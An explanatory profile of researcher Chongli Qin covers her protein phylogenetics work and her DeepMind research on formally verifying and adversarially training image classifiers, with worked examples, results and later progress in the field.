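# Chongli Qin: from protein research to verified and robust AI at DeepMind, and after

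## Chongli Qin's path from Cambridge protein research to DeepMind

Chongli Qin is a machine learning researcher who mainly studies the reliability of neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most of today's AI. As a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, she worked with Pushmeet Kohli's group on proving that networks behave as intended and training them to do so. By July 2025 she was publishing as an independent researcher. Her work matters for AI safety because ordinary testing can miss serious failures. A network that scores very well on sample data may still fail on an input that looks harmless to a person. She came to this problem from biology, where she had studied a different way data can mislead.

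When Qin gave a talk that the Effective Altruism Forum later published, the moderator introduced her as a DeepMind research scientist who had studied at the University of Cambridge and held a PhD in bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported her with a PhD studentship, according to Cambridge's record of *Power Law Tails In Phylogenetic Systems*, the paper she published in 2018 with Lucy Colwell of Cambridge's chemistry department. The university's repository also holds a thesis, *Phylogenetic Signals in Protein Data*. Its abstract covers the same problem as the paper and arrives at the same power law, so the thesis is very probably Qin's.

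Her earlier degrees and the date she joined DeepMind are unconfirmed. An unsigned profile, me.sh's *Chongli Qin*, lists a mathematics degree, a master's in scientific computing and a DeepMind internship, but it cites no sources and calls her "he" throughout. Her publications suggest she changed fields around 2018. The bibliography page *Chongli Qin* lists a 2018 paper on training verifiably robust models, and the protein paper is from the same year.

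### Protein contacts and shared ancestry

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow, but reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, so biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence.

One approach compares the versions of the same protein that evolved in different species. Researchers can line these up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one may spoil the fit unless the other changes as well, so the two columns tend to vary together.

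Colwell (2017) illustrated this with a toy table of four species in *Protein Evolution*, a winter school lecture. In the human and mouse rows, the first position holds negatively charged aspartate and the sixth holds positively charged lysine. In the cow and chicken rows, the first position holds positively charged arginine and the sixth holds aspartate. The charges have swapped places but still attract each other, as expected of neighbours in the fold.

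With thousands of sequences, such pairs can determine a whole structure. In 2012 Colwell and collaborators predicted the shape of adiponectin receptor 1, a membrane protein linked to diabetes, before anyone had determined it experimentally. When a crystal structure appeared in 2015, the prediction typically differed from it by 3.7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) across 186 of the protein's 375 amino acids.

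In the toy table, humans and mice are more closely related to each other than to cows or chickens. If their common ancestor already had the aspartate–lysine pair, the two rows record one evolutionary event, and counting them as two overstates the evidence. Worse, two positions that never touch can look linked because both happened to change on the same branch of the family tree and every descendant inherited both changes. Qin (2018) pointed out in *Power law tails in phylogenetic systems* that methods of the time still typically treated the sequences as independent samples.

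Contacts and ancestry are hard to tell apart because both affect the same statistics of the table. The table can be written as a matrix of numbers, X. Researchers search for contacts in the product XᵀX, which compares columns, and reconstruct the family tree from XXᵀ, which compares rows. The two products have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the data lies along one mode, a pattern of positions changing together. The family tree therefore affects the non-zero eigenvalues of both matrices in the same way.

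Qin and Colwell studied the effects of shared ancestry using random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of matrices filled with random numbers. Its best-known result for this purpose, the Marchenko–Pastur law, gives the spread of eigenvalues that sampling noise alone produces when the samples are independent. Qin and Colwell needed a version for samples related by descent.

The simplest case in Colwell's lecture starts with one founder sequence of p positions, each holding one of two letters. In each round, every sequence duplicates and each copy mutates m times. Each mutation flips the letter at one random position, so the correlation between two sequences is multiplied by r = (1 − 2/p)²ᵐ for each additional round since their common ancestor.

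A short calculation explains the power law. Each split in the tree contributes a mode that contrasts the descendants on one side with those on the other. Going one level deeper into the past halves the number of splits and multiplies the eigenvalue of each by a factor that approaches 2r. Because this factor is nearly constant, the eigenvalues follow a power law, forming a straight line when plotted against their rank on logarithmic scales. For 300 positions and 15 mutations per branch, r is about 0.82, so the factor is roughly 1.64. With 180 mutations per branch, 2r drops below 1 and the power-law tail disappears. This agrees with Colwell's simulations, in which branches that long erased the traces of common ancestry.

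Real family trees are much less regular. But according to the paper, the power law depends almost entirely on the length of the sequences and the average length of the branches, not on the shape of the tree. Colwell explains in the lecture that if uneven branch lengths come from a distribution with mean m and bounded higher moments (roughly, if extreme lengths are rare enough), the spectrum matches that of a regular tree with branches of length m.

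In simulations, contacts without ancestry produce a very different eigenvalue spectrum. This suggests fitting the power law to the eigenvalues of a real protein family and discarding the largest modes, where ancestry dominates. Colwell showed that discarding the largest modes recovered contact predictions from the raw covariance for two enzymes, dihydrofolate reductase (about 8,000 sequences) and trypsin (about 30,000).

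Later work supports the explanation of the problem more strongly than the proposed correction. Rodriguez Horta and Weigt (2021), in *On the effect of phylogenetic correlations in coevolution-based contact prediction in proteins*, scrambled real alignments to remove any correlation due to contact. The scrambling kept each column's mix of amino acids and roughly preserved how much each pair of sequences differed. Across 60 protein families, the scrambled data had the same heavy tail of large eigenvalues as the natural data, so ancestry alone is enough to produce it.

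They then ran direct coupling analysis, a widely used method that fits one statistical model to all positions at once to separate direct links from indirect ones. Ancestry had only a weak effect on the strongest couplings, which researchers use to predict contacts. In the simplest version of the method, the couplings come from the inverse of the covariance matrix, and inversion turns an eigenvalue λ into 1/λ. Ancestry dominates the modes with large eigenvalues, so those modes contribute least to the couplings. *A multi-scale coevolutionary approach to predict interactions between protein domains* gives a similar explanation, linking the strongest couplings to the small eigenvalues.

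Discarding the large modes therefore helps raw covariance more than it helps methods that already invert the matrix. It could still improve those methods' lower-ranked contact predictions, since Rodriguez Horta and Weigt found that the false couplings due to ancestry were about as large as those behind the first wrong predictions.

### AlphaFold

Deep learning soon overtook this style of analysis, partly by incorporating it. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, with statistics from sequence alignments among its inputs. It ranked first at CASP13, the 2018 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures before the experimental answers become public. Qin co-authored the 2020 *Nature* paper describing the system, and Rankless' *Chongli Qin*, a page of citation data, lists *Nature* among the journals that have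 published her. It is unclear from the byline which part of the system she worked on, though her doctorate had dealt with the kind of data that the network used. Later versions went much further. Arcadia Science (2024) examined the 214 million proteins in the AlphaFold database and found strong biases from shared ancestry there too, associated with differences in accuracy.

### Scores, perturbations and proofs

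Most of Qin's work at DeepMind concerned other networks, above all image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential turns every logit into a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. If the logits for cat, dog and bird are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. Adding the same number to all three logits wouldn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. The class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability, so a proof about which class ranks highest can leave out softmax and use the differences between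 logits, which are easier to handle.

A classifier can give a wrong answer a probability near 100%, because such a probability means only that one logit stands well above the rest. In her talk, Qin showed a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly. After a slight change that left the image looking almost identical, the classifier gave nearly 100% probability to "gibbon". A small change chosen to make a network err is called an adversarial perturbation. Qin explained that an attacker can pick the wrong answer in advance and steer the network to it, and that some single perturbations change the output on most of the images they are added to.

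To study the problem exactly, researchers fix a perturbation radius, the most that any one input value, such as a pixel, may change. A radius of 8/255 allows each pixel to move by up to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. They can then write down what the network should do. For an image x of class y and a radius ε, the requirement is that

z_y(x′) − z_j(x′) > 0

for every other class j and every image x′ whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x. This is a specification, a precise statement of what a network's outputs must satisfy for every input in a given set. Robustness to small perturbations is only one example. Qin also mentioned that the colour of a handwritten digit should not affect which digit the classifier reports, and that a network which predicts the motion of a physical system should obey the laws of physics.

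A specification must hold for every input within the radius, while a test score comes from a finite sample. Test accuracy estimates how often the network will be right on similar inputs, but it gives little information about the worst input within the radius, which may be very rare and which an attacker would deliberately look for. Checking every candidate is infeasible even for tiny images. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are already 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

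Researchers can search this space for a perturbation that works, and finding one shows that the network violates the specification. A failed search doesn't prove that the network meets it, because a better search might succeed. Formal verification provides a mathematical proof that the network meets the specification for all inputs in the set. The guarantee covers only that set, so a proof for one panda photograph at a radius of 8/255 doesn't establish what the network would do at 9/255, or with a picture of the same panda from the side.

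## Proving properties of neural networks in Pushmeet Kohli's group

Qin worked on proofs of this kind in a DeepMind team under Pushmeet Kohli, who had joined from Microsoft Research in about 2017. Kohli said in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*) that the team's purpose was to stress-test AI systems, make them behave as people expect, and prove mathematically that they do. He also ran DeepMind's science programme, which included work on protein structure, so both strands of Qin's research at the company were in areas he led.

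*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a March 2019 post on DeepMind's blog, defined a bug as any behaviour that departs from a system's specification. Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal signed the post. Qin did not, so its opinions are not necessarily hers. The notes name her as a member of the group, along with Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang, and the post cites her work on specifications.

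The post set out three lines of work. One was adversarial testing, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Uesato was the first author of two of the cited papers on it. When applied to agents that learn by trial and error, adversarial testing found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover. Some agents were as good as people on average at navigating 3D mazes but still failed on surprisingly simple ones.

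The team also trained networks to meet their specifications from the start, with Gowal taking a leading part, and developed methods of formal verification. The paper on the team's main verification method lists Dvijotham and Stanforth first. The method treats a proof as the optimisation problem of finding the largest violation that any permitted input could cause. Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so the method computes an upper limit on the answer. If that limit shows no violation, there is none. But the limit may be too loose to prove that a network meets its specification even when it does, so this is called incomplete verification.

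### Interval bound propagation

The team wanted more than testing because testing can miss a network's errors. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8. A standard attack, run for 200 steps with 10 random restarts, failed to make a network misread the digit, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same radius that made the network read the 8 as a 2. Qin was the fifth of nine authors. Asterisks beside the names of Gowal, Dvijotham and Stanforth suggest that those three led the paper.

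Their method is a form of bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, ranges that the values inside a network cannot leave. Each pixel starts with a range whose centre is its actual value and whose radius is the perturbation radius ε. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. If μ holds the centres of the incoming ranges and r their radii, the outgoing ranges have

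centre = Wμ + b

radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like any ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does most harm, so the effects add up.

Suppose a neuron computes 2s − t, where s lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and t between 0.1 and 0.3. The centres are 0.5 and 0.2, so the output centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Both radii are 0.1, so the output radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new range.

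The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice, but the ranges can be much too wide. For example, if two neurons copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, the difference between them is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two as independent, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Over many layers, such overestimates can make the final ranges useless.

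Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training networks whose ranges stay narrow. At each training step they take the final ranges and assemble the worst logits that those ranges allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Training then minimises

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y)

where z stands for the actual logits, ẑ for the worst-case ones, y for the correct class and ℓ for the usual measure of classification error. Reducing the second term favours weights that keep the ranges tight. Training on the full target from the outset is unstable, so the team began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε.

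They measured success by verified error, the share of test images for which the verifier cannot guarantee a correct answer throughout the permitted radius. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, verified error at a radius of 0.3 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96% at a radius of 8/255. The quick interval bounds alone gave 68.44% for the same CIFAR-10 network, so training had removed nearly all the slack in those bounds. A slower rival method did better on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255.

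The team also obtained the first provable results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Verified error was 93.87% at a radius of just 1/255, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The network misclassified 84.04% of images even when they were unaltered, so most of the verified error was not due to attacks. A network with ordinary training misclassified 48.84% of unaltered images.

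### Specifications beyond robustness

All these proofs concern linear specifications, which compare a weighted sum of the network's outputs with a fixed number. For example, "the correct class has a higher logit than class j" is linear because it compares the difference between two logits with zero. Once every logit has a range, the worst case is easy to find by taking the upper limit wherever the weight is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative.

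Many reasonable requirements don't fit this form. For example, a self-driving car's vision system can mistake a dog for a cat without much harm, but not a tree for another car. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues extended verification to such requirements in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019). Qin and Dvijotham contributed equally, and Qin was the corresponding author. The proofreaders they thanked included Jost Tobias Springenberg, later Qin's co-author.

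They studied three specifications. The first limits how far a classifier's answer strays in meaning from the true label. If dⱼ is the distance from the true label to label j, and pⱼ the probability that the network gives to j, the requirement on CIFAR-10 is

Σⱼ dⱼpⱼ ≤ 0.23

The distances come from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. In CIFAR-10, any two vehicles or any two animals are at most 0.22 apart, while a vehicle and an animal are at least 0.26 apart. A threshold of 0.23 therefore permits a confident mistake within either group but forbids a fully confident mistake between them. The rule is still lenient, because cat and aeroplane are only 0.28 apart. A network could give a photograph of a cat an 82% probability of being an aeroplane and still satisfy the rule, provided the remaining 18% went to "cat".

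The second specification comes from physics. A pendulum with friction loses energy, so a network that predicts its next state from its current one should never predict an increase. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, at height h and with angular velocity ω, the energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The requirement is that the predicted next state has no more energy than the current one.

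The third concerns a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up, as accounting software might. Reading a 3 and a 7 as two 5s does no damage, because the user cares about the total, which is still 10. Qin and colleagues required the expected absolute error in the sum of two digits to be at most 1.

Earlier verification methods could approximate nonlinear functions inside a network, but those functions acted on one neuron at a time. The new specifications combine several outputs. Softmax makes each probability depend on every logit, the energy rule contains squares of both inputs and outputs, and the digit rule multiplies probabilities from separate images.

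### From a nonlinear rule to a proof

Any of these specifications can take the form F ≤ 0, where F is a number computed from the network's inputs and outputs. A proof must show that F ≤ 0 for every permitted input. Finding the largest possible F directly is hard because F has many local peaks, and a search can stop at one that isn't the highest.

Qin and colleagues replaced the hard problem with a convex relaxation. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear quantity has no misleading local peaks over such a set, so standard solvers can find its true maximum. The relaxation is a convex set that contains every combination of inputs, outputs and F that can occur, along with some that cannot. Qin and colleagues call a specification "convex-relaxable" if such a set can be computed efficiently.

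For the semantic rule, multiplying through by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, leaves

F = Σⱼ (dⱼ − 0.23) exp(zⱼ) ≤ 0

If a logit lies between two known limits, its exponential lies on a curve between two known points. The relaxation allows any value between that curve and the straight line joining its ends. Similarly, for inputs from −1 to 2, it replaces the bent graph of ReLU with a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). For the energy rule, it replaces the products of inputs and outputs with new variables, which must satisfy inequalities that always hold for the real products.

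The proof that this works is by contradiction. Suppose the largest F in the relaxed set is below zero, but some permitted input makes the real F positive. The relaxed set contains every permitted input and its real output, including this one, so the largest F in the set must be positive. This contradicts the assumption.

A case with two labels shows both possible outcomes. Let the true label have distance 0 and the wrong label distance 1, with the threshold at 0.23. Then

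F = 0.77 exp(z_wrong) − 0.23 exp(z_true)

Suppose bound propagation puts the true label's logit in [3, 4] and the wrong label's in [0, 1]. F is largest when the true logit is 3 and the wrong one is 1, which gives 0.77 × 2.72 − 0.23 × 20.09, or about −2.5. This is below zero, so the specification holds. The wrong label's probability is at most about 12%.

Now suppose the true logit's range is [1, 4] and the wrong logit's is [0, 2]. In the worst case, the true logit is 1 and the wrong one is 2, which makes F about +5.1. The ranges alone therefore don't prove that the network complies. It still might, because the ranges are outer limits that the logits may never reach. If the true logit never fell below 2 and always stayed 2 above the wrong one, the wrong label would again get only 12%. The full method might detect this, because it gives the solver relaxed versions of all the layers as well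 as the final ranges.

### How much the method could prove

To measure how often their method fails to prove a specification that holds, Qin and colleagues compare the share of test examples for which it finds a proof with the share for which an attack, restarted from 20 random points, finds no violation. The true share of examples that satisfy the specification must lie between the two, so a small gap means that the method misses few of them.

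On CIFAR-10 the gap for the semantic rule stayed below 0.9 percentage points at every radius up to 6/255. The digit sums were harder. The main text gives a gap of under 1.5 points up to 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255, but the appendix reports 4.2 and 19.9 points for what appears to be the same network and task. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The gap grew as digits were added, and with four digits it was 51.8 points at 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspected that the cause was the products of probabilities, which their relaxation handles loosely.

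The pendulum has only three state variables, so they could compare their proofs with a brute-force search over 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the relaxation proved the energy rule for 70.00% of test examples, and the search found it satisfied for 73.98%. At 0.06, the difference grew to 22.05 points. A grid can miss a violation that falls between its points, so the search figures may be slightly too high. The relaxation ran about ten times faster than the search.

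They then examined whether such proofs reveal anything that ordinary test scores don't. For each task they trained two networks, A and B, with similar test performance, but A satisfied the specification more often. On the pendulum at a radius of 0.06, the method proved the energy rule for 64.16% of examples with A and 34.53% with B. B had the lower average error on single predictions, 0.054 against 0.072. But when each network predicted 200 steps in a row, using its own output as the next input, A followed the real pendulum closely and came to rest, while B kept swinging.

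This is good evidence that the energy rule matters, though training had explicitly penalised A for getting the energy wrong. A simpler check, such as counting energy increases on test data, might also have revealed B's flaw. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. The method proved the semantic rule for 93.5% of examples with A and 84.3% with B, but the only evidence that A behaves more sensibly is a set of pictures showing how each network labels blends of a few photographs.

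### The problem of scale

The networks in this research were tiny, which is the obvious objection to it. The CIFAR-10 classifier had 860,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each proof took 3 to 10 seconds. The digit reader had 15,880 parameters and the pendulum model 120. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that "further work is needed to scale these algorithms to real applications". The abstract of *Neural Network Verification*, a later Los Alamos National Laboratory talk on the team's research, still described finding methods that are both tight and scalable as a challenge.

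Later researchers have made more progress on tightness than on size. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, split a range in two whenever it is too wide for a proof and treat each half separately. Over a shorter range, the straight lines that enclose a curve lie closer to it, so the relaxation is tighter. They tested this on networks that plan the output of power stations, where the constraints involve sines, squares and products. Their tool proved 22 of 23 cases, compared with 16 without splitting, and an attack found a real violation in the remaining case.

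Until recently, such rules were awkward even to write down. The first version of VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for specifications, supported only a single network with one input and one output. To express a rule like Qin's digit sum, which uses the same classifier twice, researchers had to merge the copies into one artificial network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction.

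The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what verification can now do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ranks 13 tools. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, settled 3,108.

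These scores depend on which problems people submit, and many of the problems are small or simplified. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but in some of the problems that use it, an attacker can change only one pixel. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as today's language models, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. In a benchmark on chatbot safety, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the proof covers only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

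Since Qin's team worked on this task in 2018, progress has been much greater for smaller perturbations than for larger ones. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the team's verified error of 67.96% meant that it could guarantee correct answers for 32.04% of test images. The best network in the 2026 benchmark, trained with a method derived from interval bound propagation, reaches 35.49%. At a radius of 2/255, the guaranteed share has risen from 50.02% to 66.04%.

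## Training robust networks, and her public argument for safer machine learning

Alongside her work on proofs, Qin also tried to build networks that withstand the strongest attacks researchers can devise. This goal is less demanding because it requires no guarantee against attacks that nobody has thought of. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a fixed radius.

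The standard way to raise it is adversarial training, which means training a network on perturbed inputs chosen to raise its error. Ordinary training minimises the average loss ℓ(x), a measure of how wrong the network is about an image x. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max ℓ(x + δ)

where the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the radius ε. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so researchers approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent. The search starts from a random perturbation and computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the radius, and repeats. Each step needs another backward pass through the network, so an attack of 30 steps makes training many times more expensive.

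Training with fewer attack steps takes less computation but can fail completely. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, at a radius of 8/255. The networks trained with one or two steps classified about 84% of unaltered images correctly, but their accuracy was zero under a very strong attack. Training with four steps raised accuracy under that attack to 45.91%, and using 16 added only 0.23 percentage points.

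In the networks that failed, training had made the loss misleading to an attacker. If the loss is the height of a landscape, the attacker tries to climb by following the slope. This works well on smooth ground. On jagged ground, the slope at one point is a poor guide to where the peaks are, so a short climb misses high peaks nearby. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. It makes a network look robust in weak tests, but a more patient attacker then breaks it.

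### Local linearization

Qin and colleagues measured how jagged the landscape was by comparing the loss with its straight-line approximation:

g(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient at the original image, and δ·∇ℓ(x) is the predicted change in loss. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.2 and a perturbation is predicted to add 0.1. If the loss after the perturbation is 2.3, the gap is 2.0, and an attacker relying on that gradient would have had no reason to try that perturbation. γ, the largest gap within the radius, was around 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more.

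A small γ limits what an attacker can do, because for every permitted perturbation

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

In other words, the loss can't change by more than the gradient predicts plus the largest gap. The team therefore trained networks to minimise

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ is now the perturbation with the largest gap, and λ and μ set the weight of the two penalties. The inequality is a theorem, but the method is not formal verification. It estimates γ with a short gradient search, and the true value could be larger.

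A short search was enough. A CIFAR-10 network trained with two search steps and only the penalty on γ reached 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training had scored zero. This is probably because the new penalty applies to jaggedness in the loss landscape, so the network can no longer lower its training loss by making the landscape jagged.

The biggest gains were on ImageNet. At a radius of 4/255, the new method reached a robust accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Its accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 specialised chips. The team tested only 1,000 images, so chance could shift each score by about three points either way, but the lead is larger than that. They also had to leave out their strongest attack, which tries every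 wrong class and would have taken days with 1,000 classes.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the improvement was smaller. With the same network design, the method reached 52.81%, against 49.79% for adversarial training and 50.53% for a rival method, TRADES. The network released by TRADES's inventors, which has a different design, scored 52.58% in the same test, so the two methods performed about equally.

The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. The network scores 52.84% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Four other defences on the list, all published in 2019 or 2020, score below 2%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) used the same gap as a penalty to prevent "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden loss of robustness that can occur when training relies on attacks that take little compute.

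### Many small improvements

By 2020 progress on CIFAR-10 had slowed, and it was unclear which of the many proposed refinements to adversarial training helped. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks to test them in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Qin was the second of five authors. Their baseline had a robust accuracy of 50.80% at 8/255, or 58.41% with 500,000 extra images from a large web collection. The extra images were unlabelled, so an ordinary classifier assigned their labels.

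The table shows how many percentage points some of the changes added to the baseline.

| Change | Without extra images | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES in place of standard adversarial training | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Averaging the network's weights over the course of training | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| A smooth function called Swish in place of ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Showing the network the extra images more often | – | +0.95 |

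TRADES penalises a network separately for misclassifying the original image and for changing its output under attack. Ten repeats of the baseline varied by about a quarter of a point, so these gains are probably real, though modest. Larger networks also did better, and deeper ones could beat wider ones with the same number of parameters. Other smooth replacements for ReLU didn't reliably help.

The choice of extra images also mattered. Using a new selection of 500,000 images instead of 200,000 raised robust accuracy from 57.29% to 59.12%. With a million images it was 58.89%, a drop small enough to be noise. Gowal and colleagues suggested that the additional images were less relevant, since each larger set included images ranked lower for resemblance to the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

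Combining the best choices gave 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them, up from previous records of 53.74% and 59.53%. Nearly half of the gain with extra images came from using a larger network. The network that reached 65.88% had 267 million parameters, and a version with 36 million reached 62.80%.

Misleading gradients were still a problem. One network, trained with the MART method, scored 71.08% against a 20-step attack but 60.63% against the team's full set of attacks. On the weaker test alone, it would have seemed better than the eventual record holder.

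### Robust accuracy since 2020

The record on the same test has risen by eight or nine points since Qin's 2020 paper, to about 74% to 75%. The top network on RobustBench scores 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). A modified version of that network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

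Making networks robust also still lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, none published after 2024, with ordinarily trained networks. On unaltered images, the robust networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that greater scale will close the gap. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. In a small study, they showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that people would also score about 90% on the test. The attack had altered roughly a tenth of the images so much that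 the original label no longer fitted.

These scores are more than double the share of images on which the best network in the 2026 verification benchmark is guaranteed to answer correctly. The difference doesn't show how many attacks remain undiscovered, because the figures come from different networks. One RobustBench network trained for verification withstands AutoAttack on 32.64% of images and is proven robust on 32.24%, so almost all of its robustness is proven. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leaderboard's top network.

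### From pixel noise to realistic variation

A photograph can also change in ways that pixel noise doesn't capture, such as different lighting or make-up. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019), on which Qin was joint first author, extended adversarial training to such changes. The team used StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces and represents coarse features such as pose separately from fine ones such as colouring. Their method keeps a face's coarse features, searches for the fine features most likely to make the classifier fail, and trains the classifier on the resulting images. This raised a smile detector's accuracy on ordinary test photographs from 90.22% to 92.29%, cutting errors by 21%. It also improved accuracy on the three other facial attributes they tested, whereas training against pixel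 noise lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. The method depends on knowing that the fine features are irrelevant to the label, and the team acknowledged that "it is not always known" which variations should matter.

### Her talk on safer machine learning

Qin made the case for this research to a general audience in "Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning", a talk that the Effective Altruism Forum published. The transcript has no date or event name, but she described the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as recent. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so she probably spoke that year or soon after. The talk lasted about ten minutes, followed by a longer question session.

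Qin began with the field's successes in recognising and generating images, folding proteins, playing Go and writing text. She argued that as these systems become more powerful, their developers have a growing responsibility to understand and reduce the risks. Her first examples of failure were adversarial perturbations, such as the one that caused an image of a panda to be classified as a gibbon. She said the same weakness could be catastrophic in a self-driving car.

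Her next example, which involved no attacker, was prejudice in GPT-2. Researchers had given the model openings such as "the man worked as" and "the woman worked as", and the continuations changed drastically and showed heavy prejudice. The same happened with "the Black man" and "the White man". She warned that a product using such a model to complete people's sentences could reinforce society's existing prejudices.

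Qin traced all these failures to how networks learn from limited data. A network picks up whatever patterns help it fit the data, including accidental and undesirable ones, and ordinary training does not specify which patterns to ignore. Her remedy was "specification-driven" machine learning, in which developers decide what a system must do and train it to comply, whether or not it would learn to do so from the data alone. Besides robustness and consistency with physical laws, which she and her colleagues had already studied in Kohli's group, she mentioned differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.

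To do this, she recommended adversarial training against both small perturbations and realistic changes, such as a different skin tone for a smile detector. She reported that training against realistic changes had reduced the difference in accuracy between two skin-tone groups from 33% to 3.8%.

Neither method gives a guarantee. In the talk, Qin introduced her focus as "robust and verified" machine learning but didn't explain formal verification, and she claimed only that the training methods improve compliance "to some extent". She said nobody had yet built an image classifier that fully withstands small perturbations.

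Several of the questions were about policy. Qin said that powerful machine learning needs regulation, because a classifier can do very well on the usual measures and still behave in completely unexpected ways. Asked why she trusted others to use DeepMind's technology safely, she said she was very confident, since her team's sole purpose was to check the algorithms that DeepMind deployed. When the moderator pressed her on use by third parties, she said it depended on the application. That is a weaker assurance, because checking an algorithm before release doesn't prevent a customer from misusing it afterwards.

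An audience member asked whether an attacker could still defeat an adversarially trained network. Qin answered that developers must test a system with much stronger attacks than they used to train it. Her research on gradient obfuscation supports this.

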